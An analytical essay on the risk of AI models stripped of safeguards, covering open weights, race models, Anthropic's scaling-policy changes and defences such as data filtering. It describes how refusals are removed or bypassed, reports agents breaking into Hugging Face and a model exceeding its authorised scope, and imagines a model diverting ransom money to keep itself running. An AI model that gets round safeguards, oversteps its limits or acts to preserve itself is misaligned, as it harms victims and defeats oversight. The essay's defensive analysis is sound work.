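# Defending against AI models built without safeguards: the race between careful and less careful actors

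## What the race is, and who takes part in it

An AI model without safeguards carries out harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones, either because its developer never trained it to refuse or because someone later removed its refusals. Anyone can download such models. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, say they take precautions against misuse of their systems and against losing control of them, but nobody else has to follow those precautions. Several AI researchers have argued that competition between developers and the free availability of strong models make it likely that someone will run a dangerous one. Everyone else would then have to defend against it.

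### Weights, safeguards and agents

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts billions of weights until the network gives useful answers, and the finished list of weights is the model. Anyone who has the list can run, copy and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and much of the argument follows from that difference.

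The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot, and run them on their own hardware. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else might use examples of the model complying with requests its developer taught it to refuse.

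Downloading a model's weights makes it possible to get around several kinds of safeguards. Fine-tuning can undo trained refusals because they are stored in the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten hostile examples, at a cost of under $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. Filters on input and output are separate programs, so a person running a private copy can leave them out; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling them trivial. Companies monitor use through customer accounts, which a private copy doesn't have. The developer also can't recall a model once people have copied it.

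Models stripped of their safeguards are common. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, later found more than 8,000 listings there under "abliterated", the hobbyists' word for a model that no longer refuses requests. These counts indicate how popular the practice is, but very little about how capable the models are. Keeping weights closed doesn't fully protect a model either. Qi and colleagues' cheap attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold. OpenAI could at least inspect or withdraw that service, but nobody can withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them.

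An agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, so that it can act and see the results. A short program can do this by showing the model its instruction and the result of its last action, asking for the next action, carrying it out and repeating. Suppose a student rents a server, sets up an open-weight model as an agent, opens a payment account with a few thousand dollars in it and gives the agent one instruction, to find small businesses with broken websites and offer to repair them for a fee. The student then goes travelling and forgets about the agent, but it keeps writing to customers, doing repairs, collecting fees and paying the server bill. It stops only when the money runs out or when someone who controls the machine, the account or the network cuts it off.

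A persistent agent acts for days or longer without a person directing each step. If it also rents a second server and sets up a working copy of itself there, it is a replicator, and switching off the first machine does not stop the copy.

### Obedient models and models with aims of their own

People use "rogue AI" for two dangers that call for different defences. A model without safeguards does what any operator asks, so the danger comes from the operator. An unaligned model pursues aims that neither its developer nor its operator intended, so it can do harm even when the operator means well and every safeguard is in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists crime, cyberattacks and weapons development under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also separates the two dangers, and adds that no developer can permanently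 align a published model against either.

The same system can be both a tool that people misuse and a danger in its own right. Suppose a criminal group downloads an open-weight model, strips out the refusals and uses it to break into company networks for ransom. At first the model obeys, and the danger comes from the group. But earlier training, which rewarded finished tasks, has also left the model with a tendency to first make sure it can keep running. It starts moving part of the ransom into an account the group cannot see, and pays for its own servers. Arresting the whole group would then not stop the attack, and the group could not call it off if it wanted to.

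Removing a model's refusals might also make it behave badly in ways its user did not ask for. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (Dickson, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly across many unrelated kinds of request. Removing refusals is a different sort of training, so the result does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a tampered model is merely obedient.

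Police can deter, arrest or bargain with a malicious operator. But if the operator means well and the model is unaligned, he may be the defender's best ally, because he holds the passwords and also wants the model stopped.

### Two races

Developers race one another for customers, investment and, where states take part, military advantage. Each has a reason to skip a test or release early if it expects a rival to do so. Economists try to quantify this pressure with race models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that this competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems and hand decisions over to them, even though nobody gains from the overall result.

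Attackers and defenders are in a different race, over who gets a given capability first and who puts it to use sooner. When a new model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders want months of lead time, when only they have the model, so that they can repair the flaws before attackers have one as good.

Competition between developers affects the race between attackers and defenders, because a developer that trails the leaders can win users by publishing its weights, which gives both groups the same model on the same day. Whether that helps defence is disputed. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights seem at least as likely to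 make safeguards harder to develop. Anthropic and the companies that signed the letter all have products to sell. One incident does support the signatories' argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models misclassified the work as an attack.

### The argument, step by step

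In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay published on 22 May 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that once the recipe for a rogue AI is generally accessible, one or a few genocidal people are enough to build one. He thought that a rogue AI could also arise through accidental misalignment, and that competition would favour more autonomous systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues listed the kinds of people who would release an AI agent on purpose: those who want to cause harm, those who believe that AI development should go as fast as possible, and those who think AIs deserve freedom. Their example was ChaosGPT, which somebody built within a month or so of GPT-4's release and instructed to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. ChaosGPT was weak, and it ran on a closed model whose filters its maker had bypassed, but it showed that at least one person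 was willing to release an agent meant to cause harm.

Andrew Dickson shifted the argument to open models in an Alignment Forum post, which the *Open Source AI* index dates to 10 March 2025. He expected states and leading laboratories to keep some basic precautions even in a race, because they have the money and motive to do so. He thought people building on open models "in the wild" were more likely to cause trouble. Most of the researchers he asked disagreed. They expected dangerous behaviour to appear first inside the laboratories, which would leave time to stop releasing open models. Dickson replied that a laboratory might keep quiet about it, nobody had agreed what would count as a warning, other developers would keep releasing open models, and governments had not committed to stopping them.

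Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. At least one actor with access to a capable model will run it with few precautions, out of malice, carelessness, conviction or competitive pressure.
2. Safeguard-free models will reach any given strength soon after the best closed models do, with a lag too short for society to adapt unprompted.
3. Someone will set such a model to work as a persistent agent, and an agent of that strength can do serious damage, pay its own way and perhaps copy itself.
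4. Limits on chips, weights and releases will delay this without preventing it everywhere.
5. Defenders will therefore face such agents, and need to use whatever lead time they have to repair and equip themselves.
6. Some agents will get loose all the same, and somebody will have to find and remove them.
7. The outcome then depends on whether defenders, with the careful developers' AI on their side, can hold the damage to a tolerable level at a cost they can bear.

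It is easy to nod through the first steps and treat the last as settled. A calculation in Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the sequel to his essay, shows why that would be a mistake. He asks for four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change in any relevant way. P_A is the chance that within ten years we know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford. Given that, P_B is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and P_C the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the chance that existing defences protect us even so. The risk is then roughly

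P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With invented values of 0.8 for P_A, 0.5 for both P_B and P_C, and 0.9 for P_D, the risk is 6%. Raising P_B and P_C to 0.9 increases it only to about 8%, while lowering P_D to 0.5 instead increases it to 30%. So someone who is sure that somebody will misuse the technology, but unsure about the defence, still has most of their uncertainty about the risk.

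Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. This holds if dangerous people are rare. If one person in a million would misuse the model, cutting the number of users from a million to a thousand lowers the chance that at least one of them would misuse it from about 63% to 0.1%. If one person in a thousand would misuse it, the same cut lowers that chance only from near certainty to about 63%.

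### Who the actors are

Less careful actors differ a good deal in what they need and in what they are after. The motives below are partly guesswork.

| Actor | What it needs | What it wants | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Data centres and engineers of its own, or a downloaded or stolen model | Military and intelligence advantage | Deliberate attack; agents that act faster than their commanders can follow |
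| Criminal group | A stripped open-weight model, rented or hijacked machines, a way to move money | Money | The operator's intent |
| Company | An open-weight model or its own, and some engineers | Profit and speed, with no wish to harm anyone | An unaligned agent with too much freedom |
| Hobbyist | A download, and a home computer or a rented server | Curiosity, a joke, a model that never refuses; rarely, destruction | Carelessness, now and then malice |
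| Leading laboratory testing with safeguards off | Its own strongest model and a sealed test environment | To learn the worst the model can do | A test that reaches real systems |

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that the effort of running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. It adds that one such actor can remove a model's safeguards and pass the result on to many people. They would still need machines to run it. A commenter under Dickson's post pointed out that open weights do not supply the computing power to run a model at scale, but that someone who only wants instructions for a weapon needs very little of it. A hobbyist is therefore a more plausible source of instructions for a weapon, or of a single rogue agent, than of ten thousand agents working together.

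Testing models without safeguards is good practice, so a laboratory that does it seems out of place among careless actors. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends judging open-weight models by what they do after malicious fine-tuning. But during such a test, the model may be more capable than anything a criminal could download, and only the isolation of the test environment takes the place of the missing safeguards.

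Anyone preparing a defence can take the seven steps in order. The first is to judge whether a less careful actor will appear at all, and the second is to estimate when a safeguard-free model of a given strength will exist. The third is to learn what defenders would face, first from experiments and then from the attacks that agents have already carried out. The next three are defensive measures: limiting who can build or obtain such a model, equipping defenders before attackers, and finding and removing agents that are loose. The last is to judge whether careful actors' AI can hold off careless actors' AI, which depends on all the other steps.

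## Judging whether a less careful actor will appear

Less careful actors have already appeared with weak models, as ChaosGPT and the thousands of open-weight models stripped of their safeguards show. It is harder to predict whether someone will be as careless with a model strong enough to do serious damage. At any time, only a few companies hold the strongest models, and they say they take precautions. The answer depends on whether competition leads these companies to weaken their precautions, and on how many other people later hold models of the same strength. Two theories from the 2010s address these questions: a mathematical model of a race between developers, and the "unilateralist's curse", an argument about groups in which any single member can act for everyone.

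### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish, so their safety levels make no difference.

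A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, and skill matters more when µ is larger. Dropping every precaution gains a team at most one point, so if µ is 10, the most skilled team will usually win whatever its rivals do. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by dropping precautions.

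Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start with complete safety, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Each then has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 1 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.01. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, and the same is true for its rival, so both keep lowering their safety.

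As safety falls, though, a win is worth less because it is more likely to end in disaster. At s = 0.5, another cut would gain a team 0.005 and lose it 0.005, so both teams stop. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team still has an even chance of winning, but half of all races now end in disaster.

The same balance for any number of teams gives s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

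1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en. Above that, skill counts for so much that no team gains by cutting corners, and the risk is zero.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team can afford to be careful, while a weak one has to gamble. Writing K for en − e + 1, a team chooses s = x/K, or complete safety if x is greater than K. The risk is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is less than K, and K^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

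If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety lower than the leader's by at least Δ, which leaves it with a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader holds its safety down to Δ/e. A team that is far ahead can be careful, and a team that is barely ahead can't. The risk is

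1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is less than e, plus (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) when it is greater.

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
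| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more hostility usually make the race more dangerous. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With hostility e = 0.5 and the importance of skill µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

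The race is safest when no team knows where it or its rivals stand, because a team that learns it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. AI companies now publish test results for each new model, and outsiders rank the models within days, so the last column is probably closest to the companies' situation. Keeping results secret might help, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

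Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. But the same mechanism can lead real companies that would all prefer a safe race into a dangerous one. The equations also omit the harm a careless loser can do, which matters a great deal here because a developer in fifth place can publish its weights, and a criminal who never entered the race can download them.

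### One careless actor among many

When any one of several people can do something that affects everybody, the decision tends to fall to whoever most favours doing it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if each person relies on their own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, even when everyone in it wants only the common good. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from a similar effect at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

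Suppose publishing a model's weights would do harm, scored as −1. Ten well-meaning developers each have a copy and estimate the score. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The weights become public if even one developer publishes them, and the chance that at least one of the ten makes this mistake is 82%.

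The same arithmetic applies whatever the reason for the release. If each of n developers has a probability p of releasing a dangerous model, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Even if each developer independently has only a 5% chance of releasing a model without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 40% with 10 developers and 64% with 20.

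But developers' choices aren't independent. They hire from one another, read the same research and answer to many of the same investors and governments. The chance of at least one release is between 5%, if all ten would always decide alike, and 50%, if no two would ever both release. The upper figure is the sum of the ten separate chances.

A more realistic case is a shared pressure that comes and goes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of fierce commercial competition, in which each developer has a 41% chance of releasing the model, and that otherwise each has a 1% chance. Each developer's average chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one release drops from 40% to about 19%. This is only partly reassuring, because if that competition does occur, defenders should expect about four releases rather than one.

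Developers also respond to what others have done. A company might publish its model because a rival just did, which increases the number of releases but not the chance of a first one. Or a company might notice that nine competent rivals have considered the same question and held back, and conclude that its own estimate is probably too optimistic. A developer who corrects for the bias in this way is less exposed to the unilateralist's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the common view of the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents alike. Unfortunately, the correction works only if every developer makes it, so the outcome depends on the developers least inclined to do so.

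*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity, under which people would defer more to the group. That is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone. It affects whether we should regret a model's release, but not our estimate of whether somebody will release it.

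For a practical forecast, the number of actors probably matters more than any of these refinements. If only five laboratories have a model of a certain strength, all five may well be careful with it, but once an equally strong model can be downloaded, thousands of people can choose whether to be careful.

### Pledges and pauses in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic is the best-documented example of competitive pressure because it wrote down its reasoning. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would pause training any model at least as capable until that security was in place. As a last resort, it would delete the weights.

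A footnote in the same document allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. Anthropic would also say openly how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the first edition, in 2023, contained only a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency".

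The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains the general pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason that could almost have come from the race model: if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The company now lists what it will do regardless of its competitors, and separately what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. It promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both of which concern models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress:

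- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

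The promise about a lead closely resembles the equation s = Δ/e, in which the front-runner's lead limits how careful it can be. The promise about careful competitors adds something the race model lacks, which is a way for teams to be careful together if each can see what the others are doing. Neither promise covers the case that worries most people, in which several companies are nearly tied and one of them is reckless.

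In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the strongest of its security levels as "currently not possible". All this may be true, but it is also convenient for a company that makes money by releasing models.

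Anthropic's self-replication threshold stopped being binding sixteen months before the February 2026 policy that some critics have said dropped it. The 2023 policy, as a commenter quotes it in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously, defined as success on half of a set of test tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically trigger new safeguards. It explained that the abilities it originally had in mind did not justify the higher standard. The May 2025 version still mentioned autonomous replication as a capability that might deserve attention around the checkpoint. The February 2026 version mentions it only in the record of past changes.

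Observers disagree about how much it matters that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause, and they note that it kept all its existing protections. They also see some merit in admitting to a constraint instead of keeping a promise that the company would break under pressure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy read as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases beyond the two listed. Outsiders can't hold the company to this stated intention as they could to a promise.

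The effect on other companies may be larger. Eleven had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Developers' choices affect one another. If every developer reasons that it adds little to the risk given what the others are doing, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leading companies stopped some of their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It paused training again in September after further incidents, and told the Associated Press that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which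 did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators within the companies and coordinating the speed of development in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match the commitment on evaluators.

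These pauses are evidence against the simplest reading of the race model, in which nobody dares to slow down. They make sense if a disaster is worse for the company that causes it than for its rivals, whereas the model treats it as equally bad for every team. A company whose own agents attack somebody faces lawsuits, angry customers and possibly new laws, which its rivals mostly escape, so it has its own reasons to stop after an accident. The pauses are weaker evidence about what a company would do before an accident, or how long it would stay stopped while a competitor moved ahead. We can also infer little from them about criminals and hobbyists, who have no comparable reputation to protect.

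### Reasons to expect more care

Dickson's expectation that states and large laboratories will keep up some basic precautions is reasonable. A government that loses control of a military agent harms itself, and a few extra engineers cost very little compared with a data centre. Anthropic's record suggests that this argument holds only for some precautions. The company met its previous security and misuse standard at what it calls reasonable cost, and it has promised to keep those protections whatever its competitors do. But it would no longer promise on its own to provide security good enough to keep out the most capable states. So I would expect actors in a race to keep cheap precautions, but they may drop expensive ones.

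Another worry is that talk of a race can create one. In the race model, a team's behavior depends on how hostile it thinks the contest is, measured by e. Persuading two governments that the other's success would be as bad as a catastrophe could raise e from, say, 0.5 to 1. With µ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, that change alone raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to 50%. A company can likewise justify almost any shortcut by pointing to a rival who might be worse, and outsiders may have no way to check whether the rival exists.

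The usual reply is that developers were competing for customers long before anyone had a theory about it, and that keeping quiet would not make them stop. Both sides are partly right. Companies can also compete over safety, and Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. One way to judge whether competition really constrains a company or is just an excuse is to see what the company does to remove the constraint. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone, and that its efforts so far seem to fall short of what its own reasoning implies.

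Most of the researchers Dickson asked saw loss of control as mainly a problem inside laboratories, which would encounter it first. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this view, since the agents responsible belonged to a leading laboratory rather than to someone who had downloaded a model. Researchers may also study careful laboratories because only those laboratories would use their safety techniques, without believing that everyone will be careful.

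Dickson doubted that a laboratory would report what it found. Reporting commitments have improved a little since he wrote. Anthropic had promised in 2025 to publish summaries of its safety reports for models it deployed. Its 2026 policy also requires it to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. But the company still makes that decision itself and can redact what it publishes.

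His other doubt, that nobody had agreed on what would count as a warning, looks stronger now. Anthropic admits that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Stronger models came out before the longer laboratory studies were finished. Such an ambiguous warning might not persuade a competitor to hold back its weights, and even a clear one would help only if it came well before an open-weight model could do the same things.

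## Estimating when a safeguard-free model of a given strength will exist

The laboratory that trains a new model usually has the first safeguard-free copy, because its staff can run the model without filters months before outsiders can download one as strong. Later, a spy might copy the weights, a state might train its own model, or another developer might publish the weights of an equally strong one. A defender needs to know the earliest of these dates and which kind of actor it applies to.

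### Five routes and what they cost

Training from scratch suits states and large companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training took 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels the last two figures speculative. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the three runs would cost about $8 million, $90 million and $700 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of overall ability, against 150 for GPT-5, and came out less than six months later with under a tenth of the training operations. So an actor content to be half a year behind can pay far less, if it can get the chips and the engineers.

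Almost anyone can alter an open-weight model. Fine-tuning cost less than $0.20 in Qi and colleagues' experiment, and many people don't need to do it themselves because somebody else already has. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version (one modified to suppress refusals).

Running the model costs more than removing its safeguards. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per weight, they fill 320 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs a server with several data-centre chips. A criminal group can rent such a server by the hour, but few hobbyists own one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that models that run on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to reach frontier performance.

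A skilled team can also make a downloaded model stronger. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned from a huge body of text (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Anyone who has a base model's weights can attempt the same, though it takes far more expertise than removing refusals.

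Stealing weights gives the thief the best closed model with no lag. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers by budget, including amateurs with up to $1,000, criminal syndicates with up to $1 million, and the most capable states, which might spend up to $1 billion on a top-priority operation. These are budgets for an attempt. Nobody knows how much a successful theft would cost, though an insider could make it very cheap. In 2023 somebody posted LLaMA's weights on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

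A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Taori and colleagues at Stanford did this in 2023 for under $600, when they trained a small open model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca was a simple chatbot, and copying a leading model's skill as an agent would cost far more. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance, but can look comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the claim about performance, arguing that it was true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gives the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as his example. Distillation can't begin until the better model is available, and that model's developer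 can slow it down by banning accounts and filtering answers.

A laboratory can switch off a model's safeguards for a test with almost no effort, and laboratories sometimes let government testers do the same, but very few people have this kind of access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the cyber safeguards of two OpenAI models for the tests described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke into a simulated company network. The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

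| Route | Who can take it | Cost | When, counted from the best closed model | What delays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | States, large companies | Roughly $8 million to $700 million for the final run, at the prices assumed above | At any time, even before | Chips and engineers |
| Altering an open-weight model | Anyone who can rent a server | Under $0.20 to remove refusals, plus the server | Typically several months later | Waiting for somebody to publish the weights |
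| Stealing weights | Capable states, criminal syndicates, insiders | Budgets of up to $1 million for a syndicate and $1 billion for a state | As soon as the weights exist | The developer's security |
| Distillation | Developers with a base model | Under $600 for Alpaca, far more for a strong agent | Some time after the better model becomes available | Account bans and filtered answers |
| Switching safeguards off in a laboratory | Staff and official testers | Next to nothing | The day training ends, or earlier | The laboratory's own rules |

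### Why refusals come off easily

A model gets most of its knowledge from training on an enormous amount of text. Its developer then briefly trains it to refuse certain requests, which changes what it will say much more than what it knows. A model that declines to explain how to break into a server can still have all the knowledge needed to answer, so a little more training to undo the refusal is enough to make it answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity, which helps explain why people can remove refusals and leave the rest of the model nearly intact.

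Some open-weight models have few safeguards to begin with. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports this result and says GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks. The result doesn't show that every answer would have helped an attacker, and a model that never refuses can be useful to a company testing its own defences. But an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 for such tasks may have no safeguards to remove.

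Other testers had similar experiences. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CBS News reports that Mindgard's researchers spent a week on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and changed only its written instructions. The model then produced recipes for explosives and the nerve agent sarin, and wrote the instructions for a second assistant with even fewer restrictions.

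A model also needs a program around it before it can attack anything, and such programs are easy to find. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, examines 54 papers on AI agents built for breaking into computer systems, found through a literature search in June 2026. Of these papers, 57% acknowledge that someone could misuse the agent, but only 15% report a concrete measure against misuse. By comparison, 91% describe how the researchers kept the agent from damaging their own laboratory or its targets. In 17%, the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none mention telling the company that made the model. Half of the papers come with either the agent's code or the prompts that drive it. These agents are research prototypes, and many work poorly, but they improve when given a better model. Only two papers point out that this also makes them easier to misuse.

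### Attempts to make removal harder

In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly copies the model, fine-tunes the copy to misbehave, and then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would work less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that safeguards made this way survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that modest changes to the attack's settings could defeat them. The developer has to anticipate attacks that an attacker can vary as many times as he likes on his own machine.

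Developers can instead avoid teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering out text about topics relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the methods that developers apply after training, and did no worse at unrelated tasks.

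But filtering has limits even in biology. The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. These models were much smaller than GLM-5.3, and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Only the original developer can filter the training data, so filtering doesn't help with weights that people have already downloaded.

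Filtering suits biology better than hacking because dangerous biological knowledge is fairly specialised. A model can write good software without having read how to make a pathogen more transmissible. But to find a flaw in a program, it has to understand what the code does, notice where that differs from what the programmer intended, and test the difference. It needs the same skills to repair the flaw. Removing everything that teaches them would ruin the model's programming ability, which is what most customers pay for. Z.ai described its model's cyber capabilities as emergent in the title of its announcement, "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities".

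Some evidence suggests that hacking skill can still lag behind other skills. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's model Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would have contained few examples to learn from. If that is right, K3 is an unplanned test of how filtering one model's answers affects another model trained on them. However, the accusation is unproven, and K3 still attacked a simulated company network.

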